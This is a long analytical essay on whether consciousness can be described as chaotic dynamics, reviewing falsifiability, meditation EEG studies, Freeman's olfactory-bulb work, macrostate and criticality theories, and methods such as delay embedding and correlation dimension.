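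The introspective case for chaos is mostly a list of attributes: experience is bounded, unrepeating and easily redirected. A claim about how quantities change together would be bolder. In the logistic map, for example, raising r slightly further above the crisis value of 4 shortens chaotic transients but hardly changes the Lyapunov exponent λ. If waking is a transient of this kind, and a long day moves the brain further past its crisis, then tired people should lapse into sleep more often while λ for their waking activity stays about the same. This prediction could easily be false, which makes it worth testing.

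Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s suggested that people tend to recall earlier cases by their surface features rather than by shared relations, although Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that others later disputed this. If the finding is right, the fact that chaos easily comes to mind when people think about their own thoughts is very weak evidence that thought and chaos work alike.

In *Extrascientific Uses of Physics*, the philosopher Stephen Kellert (2001) criticised mistakes that legal scholars had made when borrowing from chaos theory, but also gave a limited defence of borrowing. In an interview with Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, he advised borrowers to get the science right and never mistake the metaphor for the thing itself. For example, one can say that a legal system behaves in some ways like a chaotic system, but not that the Supreme Court is a strange attractor.

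Kellert describes one good and one bad use of chaos theory in economics. Simple economic models can fluctuate wildly by themselves, so economists need not blame every fluctuation on an outside shock. Some people also concluded that governments should not try to steady a chaotic economy at all, which he thinks is a mistake. Likewise, irregular activity in a brain recording need not come from noise or outside stimuli. Kellert also liked a critic's use of chaos theory to describe how order and randomness mix in the work of the poet H.D., and pointed out that nobody was trying to calculate the poem's Lyapunov exponent. Someone who says that consciousness literally is a chaotic attractor, unlike the critic, has to attempt that kind of calculation.

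### Claims that exclude nothing

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed testing a belief by asking what it leads you to expect to observe and what it leads you not to expect. A belief that would fit any observation rules nothing out. His example was phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things released. It gave them no advance predictions, because they worked out its connection to the fire only after seeing the fire.

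Yudkowsky made a similar criticism of "emergence" as an explanation. Given the claim that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing, he suggests deleting "emergent" and checking whether the sentence now predicts anything different, which it usually doesn't. This is a fair objection to loose use of the word, but some philosophers define it precisely, for example to mean that nobody can work out the system's behaviour without simulating it step by step. Mackey (2001), in *Another Approach to Interdisciplinary Studies*, found the same fault in a theory where "nonlinear", a term taken from chaos theory, was left undefined but used whenever self-organisation had to be explained.

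Combs's idea that the basin of the sleep attractor is steep after a sleepless night seems to fail the deletion test. Without the attractor, it becomes "people fall asleep quickly after a sleepless night", which seems to leave nothing out. The attractor would add something only if someone could measure the basin's slope separately, perhaps from how fast brain activity settles after a small disturbance, and use it to predict when a person will fall asleep.

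### A checklist

A claim about chaos and consciousness needs answers to at least seven questions before it can fail:

1. Which variables make up the state? "The brain" is not a variable, but the voltages at a given set of electrodes are.

2. At what scale? AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by a group that researches the future of AI, concludes that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem possible at every scale from molecules to societies. Chaotic neurons sometimes stop being chaotic when they join a network, and regular ones can become chaotic. Without a scale, a supporter can nearly always find some chaos, and a critic can nearly always find some order.

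3. Over what length of time? The review gives figures for how quickly small errors double in two kinds of neural activity: 5 to 10 milliseconds in one group of brainstem cells, and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the EEG during a seizure. A thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings, so one second is plenty in the first case and too short in the second.

4. Which control parameter changes, and in which direction? It could be the dose of a drug or the number of hours awake.

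5. How will anyone measure chaos? Different methods can disagree about the same recording, and so can different settings of one method.

6. What links the measurement to experience? A positive exponent is a fact about a signal, and a separate rule has to connect it to what someone feels.

7. Which results would refute the claim? The answer has to come before the data, because almost any result can be made to look expected afterwards.

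A study of flickering light shows how much the fourth question can add. According to AI Impacts, the retinas of salamanders and people respond identically to every flash below 9 flashes per second. Above 9 the response repeats every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Repeated doubling is a well-known route to chaos, and the theory also predicts repetition every eight and sixteen flashes, at frequencies that get closer together. Researchers can test whether the retina follows this route by raising the frequency slowly and looking for the eight-flash pattern.

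For consciousness, a filled-in checklist might say that λ for activity across a patient's frontal cortex, estimated from a fitted model over ten-second windows, is positive during experience and falls below zero as propofol removes it. The claim would be false if patients regularly reported having dreamed while λ was below zero. Every detail here is an arbitrary choice, and some are probably bad ones, but they make the claim specific enough for critics to challenge.

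### Five strengths of claim

Writers on chaos and consciousness often move between claims of very different strength:

| Strength | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Experience and chaotic systems have some features in common | Almost nothing, since any two things have something in common |
| Correlation | A measure of chaos varies with people's state of consciousness | A large, careful study that finds no such relationship |
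| Necessity | There is no consciousness without chaos | One clear case of experience without chaos |
| Sufficiency | Chaos of the stated kind always brings consciousness | One clear case of that chaos without experience |
| Identity | Consciousness is chaos of the stated kind | Either case above, or any other property that one has and the other lacks |

Combs makes an identity claim when he calls a state of consciousness a chaotic attractor. Landgrebe and Smith make a necessity claim, that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling. Most arguments for either kind of claim, such as the unpredictability of thought, show at most that consciousness resembles a chaotic system.

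Identity implies both necessity and sufficiency, but they don't imply identity. The animals with hearts may be the same animals that have kidneys, but a heart isn't a kidney. A necessary condition may also explain little about consciousness. Consciousness requires a supply of oxygen to the brain, but so does dreamless sleep, so blood flow alone doesn't explain consciousness. If living brains are always chaotic, chaos might be necessary in the same way. Necessity is more informative if chaos disappears and returns with experience, which is why most of the relevant experiments compare waking with anaesthesia or sleep.

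λ can also correlate with consciousness without being necessary or sufficient for it. An anaesthetic slows breathing, relaxes muscles and changes the brain's rhythms while it removes consciousness. If it also lowers λ, all four will correlate with consciousness, but only some of them, if any, will contribute much to it.

### Chaos without experience

The claim that chaos is sufficient for consciousness is the easiest of the stronger claims to attack, because chaos is common and easy to produce. Weather is chaotic, for example, but hardly anyone thinks a storm is conscious.

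A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is simpler still. Neither pendulum is chaotic alone, but together they are if they start with a hard enough swing. Without friction, a double pendulum conserves its energy and has no attractor, and with friction it eventually comes to rest. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that chaos is sufficient for consciousness, but not to the claim that a chaotic attractor is sufficient. A single pendulum with friction and a motor that pushes it at regular intervals is a counterexample to both, since for some strengths of push it has a chaotic attractor.

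Neurons in the inferior olive, a small brainstem structure that helps to time movements, oscillate and influence one another. AI Impacts reports that in guinea pigs this produces a strange attractor of dimension 2.85, in which small errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds (a λ of roughly 70 to 140 per second). The guinea pig as a whole is presumably conscious, but if a chaotic attractor were enough for consciousness, its inferior olive would have an experience of its own. So would traffic, whose flow can also be chaotic. AI Impacts also describes the EEG during epileptic seizures as clearly chaotic. If that is right, it is stronger evidence against the sufficiency claim, because some seizures abolish awareness in a brain that was conscious a minute earlier.

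None of these examples strictly refutes the idea, because nobody can check that weather lacks experience. Some panpsychists might accept that storms and traffic jams are slightly conscious. But on that view, chaos would no longer help explain the difference between a person who is awake and the same person under propofol, because even an unconscious brain has plenty of chaotic parts, at least at the scale of single cells.

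The more common reply is that only a particular kind of chaos counts. This is reasonable, since life consists of chemical reactions but not every chemical reaction is alive. But the defender then has to specify which kind, and "the kind found in conscious brains" is circular. Requiring many variables excludes the driven pendulum but not the weather, and requiring neurons excludes the weather but not the inferior olive. Requiring chaos across the whole cortex might exclude the olive, but would probably still include some seizures.

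Each new condition also raises the question of which condition is responsible for experience. If someone proposes that chaos gives rise to experience when it also combines information from many brain regions, combining the information may be enough on its own. To find out, researchers would need cases in which the brain combines information without chaos. If people in those cases still had experiences, the chaos would be unnecessary.

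### What a successful prediction is worth

A specific claim assigns a higher probability to one result than a vague claim does. Suppose an experiment can find that an anaesthetic makes brain activity more stable, less stable, or neither. Someone who holds only a loose analogy between mind and chaos has no reason to favour any of these results, and so gives each a probability of 1/3. A specific claim might give "less stable" a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. These numbers are invented, and a later section covers what experiments on anaesthesia found.

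The evidence changes the odds between the two by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result:

0.8 ÷ 1/3 = 2.4 if the predicted result occurs

0.1 ÷ 1/3 = 0.3 if either of the others does

Someone who started with even odds would now give the specific claim a probability of about 71% after a success (2.4 ÷ 3.4) or 23% after a failure (0.3 ÷ 1.3). A failure shifts the odds more than a success does, so one of each multiplies them by 0.72 and lowers the probability to about 42%. Two independent successes multiply the odds by 5.76 and raise the probability to about 85%.

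The loose analogy, by contrast, gains no support from any result when compared with equally vague accounts. A supporter can't assign a probability of 0.8 to each of the three outcomes, because the probabilities must add up to 1, even though whichever outcome occurred might feel like just what chaos theory would suggest.

A successful prediction shows only that the specific claim did better than the analogy, not that it is true. A theory without chaos might also give less stable activity a probability of 0.8, and then that result wouldn't favour either theory. Two specific claims are much easier to tell apart if they predict opposite results. Suppose one gives less stable activity a probability of 0.8, the other gives more stable activity 0.8, and each gives 0.1 to both remaining results. Either change in stability would then favour one claim over the other by 8 to 1, while finding no change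 would count equally against both.

Poor measurement weakens all of this. Suppose the method for measuring stability gives the right answer 70% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 15% of the time. Under the specific claim, the probability of seeing the predicted result is then 0.59 (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15), and the probability of each of the others is 0.205. The ratios move closer to 1, to about 1.8 and 0.6. With a measure this unreliable, testing a bold claim is not much more informative than testing a timid one.

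### Chaos in deep meditation

A recent study of meditation, and an online argument about it, show how easily these distinctions get lost. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues, 2025) examined jhāna, a series of states of deep absorption that some Buddhist meditators learn to enter, in which the senses seem to fade. The study recorded EEG from ten experienced meditators in the last four days of a ten-day silent retreat. On average, they were 61 years old and had practised for 8,820 hours. The study compared jhāna with mindfulness of breathing, which also involves attention to the breath but without the absorption. It analysed 40 sessions. The paper gives their length as 40 minutes in some places and 25 in others, perhaps because a 12-minute test with sounds followed 25 minutes of silence.

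Mago and colleagues estimated λ for each of 32 electrodes in ten-second stretches. λ was 0.63 standard deviations lower in jhāna than in mindfulness (p < 0.001), but above zero in both. Signal complexity, which measures how hard the recording is to compress, was 0.53 standard deviations higher in jhāna (p = 0.004). They conclude that jhāna brings the brain closer to criticality, with a richer range of activity and less instability.

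By the checklist's standards, this is a fairly good study. The team registered its hypotheses in advance, specified the variables, time window and method, and asked the meditators how far their senses had faded. The weak point is the measurement. Complexity and λ had a correlation of −0.95, so each accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. The team uses the lower λ as evidence that the extra complexity is structured rather than noise, but the two are so closely correlated that they are nearly the same measure, so λ provides little independent check on complexity.

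Extra noise could produce the same combination. Noise makes a signal harder to compress, and it can reduce the estimated growth in distance between neighbouring trajectories because it has already pushed them apart at the start. Fast activity of 30 to 45 cycles per second was stronger in jhāna, and tense muscles in the scalp and face can add activity in that range. The team removed bad stretches of recording by eye but describes no comparison with surrogate data, which might have shown whether noise explained the result. It also reports p values without correcting for the number of tests.

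The sound test illustrates why predictions should come first. After each silent session, the meditators heard sequences of five vowels, 20% of which ended with the wrong vowel. The brain normally responds to such surprises within a quarter of a second. Mago and colleagues first predicted a weaker response in jhāna, since the senses fade. The two tests they had registered, both at a single electrode, showed no significant difference (p = 0.24 and 0.09). When they averaged four electrodes, the early response was stronger in jhāna (p = 0.037). They now call their first prediction a mistake and treat the stronger response as a sign of criticality, because systems near a critical point should be sensitive to disturbance.

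They are open about this, and the new reasoning may be correct. But someone who had given a weaker response a probability of 0.8 would have to multiply the odds by 0.3, whether the result counted as stronger or as no change. The new account needs another experiment before its odds can be multiplied by 2.4.

An online essay from December 2025 used the study's finding in a general theory of meditation. According to the essay, the resting brain is on the ordered side of the critical point, systems on the other side are more disordered and more chaotic, and deep jhāna reduces chaos while moving the brain towards criticality. A reader pointed out that these claims conflict, because a brain that starts on the ordered side should become more chaotic as it moves towards the critical point. The study avoids this problem because its λ was positive in both conditions, so the fall in λ was a move towards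 zero.

The essay's author replied that being beyond the critical point is about gain, meaning how strongly a system amplifies a small disturbance. The author added, correctly, that high gain does not have to mean chaos. For example, the rule x → 2x doubles the difference between any two trajectories at each step, so its λ is ln 2, the same as for the logistic map at r = 4. But nothing folds the trajectories back, so x grows without limit and the motion isn't chaotic.

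The reader then asked whether gain was much the same as the Lyapunov exponent. The author agreed, and suggested that jhāna raises gain but lowers noise. But the study had found a lower exponent in jhāna, which on this definition means lower gain. When the reader pressed the point, the author conceded that the original sentence had been unclear or wrong, and that by the essay's logic, deep, calming jhāna should take the brain further from the critical point.

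The revised theory has two separate quantities. All meditation lowers noise, and some kinds also use the resulting calm to raise gain. This is an improvement, because gain and noise really are different things, even when they produce signals that look equally variable. Take the rule

x(n + 1) = g x(n) + noise of standard deviation s

where g is the gain. With g = 0.5 and s = 1, the variance of x is s²/(1 − g²), or about 1.33. With g = 0.95 and s = 0.36, it is also about 1.33. Neither system is chaotic, since λ = ln g is −0.69 in the first and −0.05 in the second. A small disturbance fades to half its size in one step in the first system but takes about 14 steps in the second, so someone who disturbs the two systems can tell them apart straight away.

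Researchers could try the same with meditators by measuring how quickly the brain's response to a click or a magnetic pulse fades in each kind of practice. For now, the results could not contradict the theory on gain in jhāna, because the author's table of meditation's effects lists that entry as unknown.

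## Linking states of the brain to experience

We cannot infer from a positive λ for a volunteer's frontal cortex alone whether the volunteer is smelling coffee, or experiencing anything at all. Connecting such a measurement to experience requires a separate rule, called a bridge principle. One example is "people have experiences only while λ for this region is positive". Another is "two smells seem alike to the extent that they evoke similar brain activity".

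Writers who describe the mind in terms of attractors often don't state the rule that links brain states to experience. This makes it easy to slip from "the brain settles into an attractor when an animal smells banana" to "the attractor is the smell of banana". Walter Freeman's research on rabbits, the best-known work on attractors in perception, shows that this is a large step.

### Smell in the rabbit

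The olfactory bulb is the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, reported recordings from the bulbs of five rabbits. Each rabbit had a permanent grid of 64 electrodes, about 3.5 mm across, that covered a fifth of the bulb's surface. The thirsty rabbits learned to lick when they smelled one odour, because water followed two seconds later, and only to sniff at another odour that brought no water.

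All 64 electrodes picked up the same waveform, but it was stronger at some than at others. In four of the five rabbits, a map of these strengths over 76 milliseconds of a single sniff identified the inhaled odour far more reliably than chance. The fifth rabbit's maps did not distinguish the odours, and neither did its behaviour. Differences in timing and frequency between electrodes contained no information about the odour.

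The maps depended on what the rabbit had learned, so the same odour could produce different maps at different stages of training. The maps stayed the same across sessions as long as the training did not change. When the experimenters introduced a new rewarded odour, or stopped rewarding an old one, the whole set of maps seemed to shift, though only by about 7% of the ordinary variation between sessions.

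The evidence for chaos was much weaker. The resting bulb's activity looked just like filtered noise in standard statistical tests. Skarda and Freeman called it chaotic because preliminary estimates of its dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe it, were between 4 and 7, whereas noise should have no such limit. The next section discusses the weaknesses of this method.

The attractors come from a model. Freeman's group wrote differential equations for the bulb and two regions connected to it, and adjusted them until the output resembled the recordings. With suitable settings, the equations produced chaotic background activity, bursts like those during a sniff, and spikes like those of a seizure. Skarda and Freeman then proposed the following cycle:

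1. Between sniffs, the bulb is on a chaotic attractor.
2. As the rabbit inhales, the surge of input changes the dynamics, and a set of limit cycles appears, one for each smell the rabbit has learned. The odour in the air puts the bulb into the basin of one of them.
3. As the rabbit exhales, the limit cycles vanish and the background chaos returns.

An unfamiliar smell leaves the bulb in a more energetic chaotic state rather than leading to one of the limit cycles, and a new pattern can form from that state. Skarda and Freeman thought that the background chaos gives the bulb quick, unbiased access to every learned pattern, and that a rabbit could not learn a new smell without chaos.

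In Skarda and Freeman's model of the olfactory bulb, a familiar smell corresponds to a limit cycle, which is not chaotic. They emphasise that the chaos stops when the bulb starts to signal. Their work therefore does not support the idea that each perception is a chaotic attractor, although it is compatible with chaotic background activity in the waking brain.

Several commentaries printed with the article questioned whether the chaos does anything useful. Stephen Grossberg, who develops mathematical models of neural networks, pointed to a network that could learn to recognise an endless series of new patterns without chaos. Skarda and Freeman replied that this network relies on precisely timed feedback, and that the pathways back to the bulb would blur the timing. This is a fair defence, since a mechanism that works in a computer may not be available to a rabbit, but it doesn't show that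 the rabbit needs chaos. Skarda and Freeman conceded that they had "no proof that chaos is essential" to recognising patterns, and that a steady state with added noise might serve as well.

Ronald Rosenfeld, David Touretzky and colleagues asked which properties of chaos the olfactory bulb needs for learning. Skarda and Freeman answered that the activity must be strong, cover the whole bulb and differ from every pattern the bulb has already learned. Random noise could also meet those requirements.

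Michael Corner and André Noest objected that the equations treat each region as a single unit, so they cannot produce the spatial maps the theory depends on. They also suspected that a map might reflect the rabbit's upcoming response rather than the odour. Skarda and Freeman answered that the maps were about as closely related to the response as to the odour.

That answer makes it hard to treat the maps as experiences. If the map changes when a smell stops predicting water, the odour may now smell different to the rabbit, or it may smell the same and the rabbit has stopped expecting a drink, and the rabbit can't tell us which. Skarda and Freeman also estimated that, even after training, about 40% of sniffs at the test odours led to the disorderly state instead of a learned pattern. Anyone who equates smelling an odour with being on its limit cycle would have to explain what the rabbit experiences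 during those sniffs.

The 1987 article proposes no such rule. Its model covers only rapid recognition, before attention is involved. Freeman (2007), in *Indirect biological measures of consciousness from field studies of brains*, suggested that the contents of consciousness are patterns of activity that extend over each hemisphere of the brain and follow one another like the frames of a film. But he also acknowledged "wide explanatory gaps" between brain activity and what people report. He added that the only available test of consciousness is to ask someone, so animals cannot be tested.

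### Dynamical Emergence Theory

Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, offer a more explicit bridge principle. They start from two assumptions:

- Inherence: what a system experiences does not depend on how anyone interprets it, so the physical basis of experience cannot depend on interpretation either.
- Structure: the relations among experiences match the relations among certain states of the system.

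They posit that any system that meets both requirements has some degree of experience. They think ordinary digital computers fail the Inherence requirement, because only convention makes a particular voltage stand for a 1. An artificial network whose own dynamics had the same structure as a brain's would have the same experiences as that brain.

A brain's exact state probably never recurs, yet people can see the same shade of red twice. The theory therefore groups exact states into coarser ones, called macrostates, and identifies the contents of experience with them. A stretch of experience is a path from one macrostate to another.

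The grouping can't be arbitrary, because an observer could divide up the states of anything, including the weather, in countless ways. Moyal and colleagues therefore require the macrostates to be the cells of a generating partition or a Markov partition. A partition divides the state space into cells that do not overlap. It is generating if the infinite sequence of cells a trajectory visits identifies the exact state it started from. It is Markov if the rule carries each cell exactly onto one or more whole cells, so the present cell determines which cells can come next.

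The logistic map at r = 4, x → 4x(1 − x), has a two-cell partition with both properties. The partition divides the interval from 0 to 1 at 1/2 into a left cell, L, and a right cell, R. A trajectory that starts at 0.20 goes on to 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and 0.59, so its sequence begins LRRLRR. A trajectory that starts at 0.21 begins LRRLRL, which first differs at the sixth letter. Each further letter narrows the range of possible starting states, and the full sequence leaves only one. The partition is also Markov, because the map stretches each cell over the whole interval.

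Cutting the interval at 0.3 instead gives a partition with neither property. The states 0.4 and 0.6 are both in the right cell, and both move to 0.96, so their sequences are identical. The rule also maps the left cell onto the range from 0 to 0.84, which includes only part of the right cell. The dynamics therefore determine which cuts have both properties, and this is meant to provide the theory with macrostates that do not depend on an observer.

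But the dynamics don't favour just one partition. Cutting the same interval at about 0.146 and 0.854 as well as at 1/2 gives four cells, and this partition is also generating and Markov. It is therefore unclear whether such a system has two possible contents of experience or four. Moyal and colleagues accept several levels of description at once, and point out that experience has levels too, since crimson is a kind of red and red is a kind of colour. This is reasonable, but it means the mathematics alone does not determine how finely to divide experience. Noise also prevents any sequence of cells from identifying the exact starting state, so macrostates estimated from a brain recording can only approximate those in the definition.

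The theory also does not require chaos, so evidence for it would not be evidence that consciousness is chaotic. For example, the motion of a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step is not chaotic, but cutting the circle into two suitable arcs gives a generating partition. Moyal and colleagues consider both chaotic itinerancy and heteroclinic sequences compatible with their theory.

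The theory has three measures, each with its own predictions:

| Measure | What researchers would compute | What it stands for | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational capacity | The complexity of the set of all paths the dynamics allow | The level of consciousness | Rises with arousal |
| Amount of experience | The complexity of the path the system actually takes | How rich experience is at the time | Rises with arousal and with the complexity of what someone sees |
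| Nature of experience | A graph of the macrostates, the moves between them and the time spent in each | The content of experience | Macrostates are as far apart as the experiences seem to the person |

Capacity is lowest when the dynamics allow every path, because nothing separates one region of the state space from another. It is also low when all the neurons fire in synchrony, because the system has few distinct states.

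When an alert person looks first at a plain coloured screen and then at a detailed scene, the amount of experience should rise while capacity stays about the same. If the person looks at a tilted bar and the experimenter turns it a little, the nature of the experience should change by as much as the bar seems to have turned. The theory can also be tested with binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and awareness switches between them. The images stay the same, so a change in macrostate would have to reflect the change in awareness.

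The prediction about similarity is the most demanding, because it covers every pair of stimuli in an experiment. But Moyal and colleagues leave open how to measure the distance between macrostates, and suggest choosing the measure that best reflects people's similarity ratings. A good fit would then not be evidence for the theory, because the researchers would have chosen the measure for its fit. They would need to choose it using one set of stimuli and test it on another. The 2019 paper proposes such studies but does not report one.

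### Mental states as macrostates

Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann had already treated mental states as macrostates in *Mental states as macrostates emerging from brain electrical dynamics* (2009). They regard psychology and physiology as two descriptions of one system, with psychology the coarser. They consider the psychological description as adequate as the physiological one if it has its own dynamical rule, so that the present macrostate helps to predict the next without the physiological details.

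Their method searches for groups of states that a system moves among freely but seldom leaves, which makes the groups metastable in the physical sense. For the ball with two valleys, it would identify the valleys from a record of the ball's positions alone. Allefeld and colleagues tried it on an EEG recording and found macrostates that corresponded to the person's mental states. One recording is a small test, but it shows that researchers can look for macrostates in brain data without deciding beforehand where the boundaries are. The method doesn't require the system to be chaotic, as the example of the ball shows.

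Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2007), in *Contextual emergence of mental states from neurodynamics*, give the mental description a larger role. They propose that well-defined mental states provide a context, which sets the standard of stability that a partition of the neural states must meet. Atmanspacher (2015), in *Contextual emergence of mental states*, describes the resulting relation between the neural and mental levels as well defined but not reductive.

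This seems to conflict with the Inherence assumption. A researcher studying sleep and waking might need one partition, and a researcher studying colours another. That is no problem if a partition is only a useful way to connect two descriptions. But if the cells are the experiences, as Moyal and colleagues hold, the right partition can't depend on which experiences a researcher is studying.

### A mapping based on criticality

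Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to experience*, base their bridge principle on criticality instead of partitions. The weak version of their ConCrit hypothesis is that being closer to a critical point makes conscious experience more likely or more intense. The strong version is that criticality is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so any significant change in someone's conscious state must come with a measurable change in the brain's distance from criticality. They limit both versions to humans and other biological systems in which researchers can assess consciousness independently.

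They also link three physical properties, all of which peak near a critical point, to aspects of mental life:

- Entropy, the variety of distinguishable activity patterns that the brain can produce, corresponds to the richness of experience.
- Internal susceptibility, the sensitivity of the brain's activity to its own earlier states, corresponds to the mind's ability to monitor itself.
- Scale-free dynamics, in which the same structure recurs at small and large scales, correspond to what the 17th-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza called adequate ideas, which grasp what is common to all things.

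The general hypothesis also predicts that the brain's distance from criticality will vary with independent assessments of the level of consciousness across waking, sleep, anaesthesia and psychedelic states. The test must measure that distance directly, because Algom and colleagues expect anaesthetics to push the brain away from the critical point in either direction.

The three separate links are harder to test. Algom and colleagues say that the three properties arise together near criticality, and that separating them is "artificial". If all three rise and fall together, no recording can show that entropy corresponds to richness rather than to self-monitoring. It's also unclear how anyone would independently measure the adequacy of a person's ideas. The strong version makes criticality necessary for consciousness, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that criticality may not be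 the only route to conscious experience.

The proposal differs from the claim that consciousness is chaotic. If the relevant critical point is the edge of chaos, λ should be near zero in a fully conscious brain, and a strongly positive λ should accompany reduced consciousness. Algom and colleagues treat the edge of chaos as only one of several kinds of criticality the brain may show, so a λ well above zero would not by itself refute them.

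### Whether an attractor explains level, content or both

ConCrit's bridge principle mainly concerns the level of consciousness, and Algom and colleagues explicitly reject a one-to-one match between neural states and particular experiences. The bridge principle for macrostates mainly concerns the content of consciousness. A claim that consciousness "is an attractor" could be about its level, its content, or both.

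If the attractor explains the level of consciousness, it should be present whenever a person is conscious, whatever they are experiencing, and absent when they are not. The most useful evidence comes from cases where responsiveness does not match experience. If someone is unresponsive under ketamine but later describes a vivid dream, their brain activity should have been on the attractor during the dream. A recording that showed no attractor during the dream would count against the claim, even if the attractor also vanished reliably under propofol.

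If attractors explain the content of experience, there must be at least as many of them as there are experiences a person can tell apart. Researchers would have to study people who stay awake while their experience changes, and show that the attractor changes with it. A single waking attractor that disappears under every anaesthetic would not explain content, because it would be the same for the smell of coffee and the sight of a face. But a chaotic attractor contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and Zhang (2022), in *Memory recall by controlling chaos*, speculates that each memory is one of these cycles, which a cue temporarily stabilises. Many contents could then share one attractor, but the attractor alone would not determine which of them a person has in mind.

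A model can also cover both. In Skarda and Freeman's diagram of the olfactory system, deep anaesthesia is a fixed point, waking rest is a chaotic attractor, and the learned smells are limit cycles that appear only in an alert, motivated animal. The general condition of the brain determines which attractors exist, and the odour determines which of them the bulb approaches. The claims about the brain's general condition and about individual smells still need separate evidence. The maps that distinguished odours would do so equally well if the background activity were noise rather than chaos, and proof that anaesthesia ends chaos in the bulb would not show that each smell has its own limit cycle.

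### The explanatory gap

Even if a well-tested bridge principle matched every macrostate of someone's visual cortex to a colour the person reports seeing, one could still ask why being in those macrostates feels like anything. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a related point in 1974, arguing that no physical account of a bat could fully capture what it is like to be one. Joseph Levine later named the problem the explanatory gap, and David Chalmers's "hard problem" is the question of how physical processes give rise to experience.

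Moyal and colleagues raise this objection against other theories, including one that identifies consciousness with convergence to an attractor. They ask why convergence should give rise to felt experience. They answer that a theory must consider what conscious states do, so they require macrostates to have effects. But a critic can ask why macrostates that have effects should give rise to experience either. They also assume that Inherence and Structure are sufficient for experience, which may attribute experience to too many systems. A motor-driven pendulum in chaotic motion also has generating partitions, so the theory seems to imply that it has a little experience unless some further condition excludes it.

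Algom and colleagues try to remove the gap between brain activity and experience with Spinoza's view that mind and body are one thing understood in two ways. If brain activity near criticality and conscious experience are the same process, no mechanism has to turn one into the other. But this doesn't explain why the process is identical to the smell of coffee and not to some other experience, or to none. Algom and colleagues accept that ConCrit's predictions don't depend on any metaphysical view, so confirming them would not confirm Spinoza's view. Werner (2011), in *Consciousness Viewed in the Framework of Brain Phase Space Dynamics*, proposes instead that subjectivity is a distinct level of reality, which arises through phase transitions in the brain, body and environment. This proposal doesn't explain why experience should arise through those transitions either.

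The best reply to the objection is that scientists can test a mapping without first closing the gap. Moyal and colleagues note that their mapping is testable even for someone who accepts only an operational definition of awareness, such as the ability to report a stimulus. For example, researchers could predict from brain recordings which of two new smells a volunteer will judge closer to a third, and the prediction could be wrong. A mapping could also be useful before anyone explains it, just as Johannes Kepler's accurate description of the planets' orbits was useful decades before Isaac Newton explained them.

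The comparison with Kepler is limited because astronomers could observe the planets directly, whereas researchers have only people's reports of their experience. Even a theory that agreed perfectly with those reports might leave some facts about experience undetermined. Suppose that smells A and B differ by one unit, B and C by one unit, and A and C by two. Swapping A and C leaves all three distances unchanged. If one person experienced A as another experienced C, and C as the other experienced A, both would give the same similarity ratings and the theory would assign them the same structure. The full set of human smells may have no such symmetry, in which case the ratings would rule out this kind of swap, but they still could not explain why either person smells anything.

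## Showing that a brain signal is chaotic

Researchers can check a simulation for chaos by running it twice from almost identical states, but they cannot rerun a brain, so they have to infer chaos from a recording of a single history. Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito conclude in *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* (2019) that certainty is possible only in a noise-free computer model. All the methods for detecting chaos in recordings can give wrong results, and several early reports of chaos in the brain turned out to be artifacts of the method.

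### Rebuilding the state space from one signal

A recording from one electrode is a list of voltages, but the state of the brain involves a huge number of variables. Delay embedding recovers some of the missing information from the signal's own past. Suppose a camera records only the angle of a swinging pendulum. One angle does not show which way the pendulum is moving, but two angles a moment apart do. More generally, one can treat m values of a signal, each separated from the next by a delay τ, as the coordinates of a single point:

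(x(t), x(t + τ), …, x(t + (m − 1)τ))

As t increases, the point traces a path through an m-dimensional space. The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this path usually gives a faithful copy of the system's attractor if m is large enough, and others later extended the proof to fractal attractors. Any m greater than twice the attractor's dimension is large enough. The copy is bent and stretched, but it has the same dimension and the same largest Lyapunov exponent λ as the original. The proof assumes a deterministic system and a perfect recording of unlimited length, whereas EEG recordings are noisy and finite.

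A poor choice of delay can ruin the copy. For a sine wave with m = 2, a quarter-cycle delay gives a circle. A very short delay makes the two coordinates almost equal, so the circle collapses towards a diagonal line. With a half-cycle delay, the second coordinate is always minus the first, so the circle becomes a line on which the rising and falling halves of the wave overlap.

A common rule sets the delay τ at the first minimum of the mutual information between x(t) and x(t + τ), which measures how much one value reveals about the other. *On the Implementation of the 0–1 Test for Chaos* (Gottwald and Melbourne, 2009) reports that this gives 0.17 time units for the Lorenz system at r = 30, about a quarter of an oscillation. A quarter-cycle of the brain's 10 Hz alpha rhythm would be 25 milliseconds. Other rules, including one based on sequences of symbols in *Selection of Embedding Dimension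 and Delay Time in Phase Space Reconstruction*, may give different delays.

If m is too small, different states land on the same point and the path seems to cross itself, so researchers usually increase m until their results stop changing. But a larger m spreads the same data over more dimensions, which leaves each point with fewer close neighbours.

One can embed any list of numbers this way, including a series of dice rolls. A tangled loop in the reconstructed space is therefore not evidence of an attractor.

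### Correlation dimension

The next step is usually to measure the dimension of the reconstructed object. In 1983, the physicists Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia proposed counting how many pairs of points lie close together. For N points, the correlation integral is

C(ε) = (1/N²) Σ Θ(ε − |x(i) − x(j)|)

where the sum covers all pairs i and j, and Θ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. C(ε) is thus the fraction of pairs that are less than ε apart. If the points lie along a line, halving ε halves this fraction. If they fill a surface, it falls to a quarter. In general C(ε) is proportional to ε^D for small ε, and the correlation dimension D is the slope of a graph of ln C against ln ε. For a fractal attractor, D need not be a whole number.

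The test for low-dimensional chaos was to repeat this for increasing values of m. Pure noise fills a space of any dimension, so its slope keeps rising with m. For an attractor of dimension 2.05, the slope should level off near 2.05.

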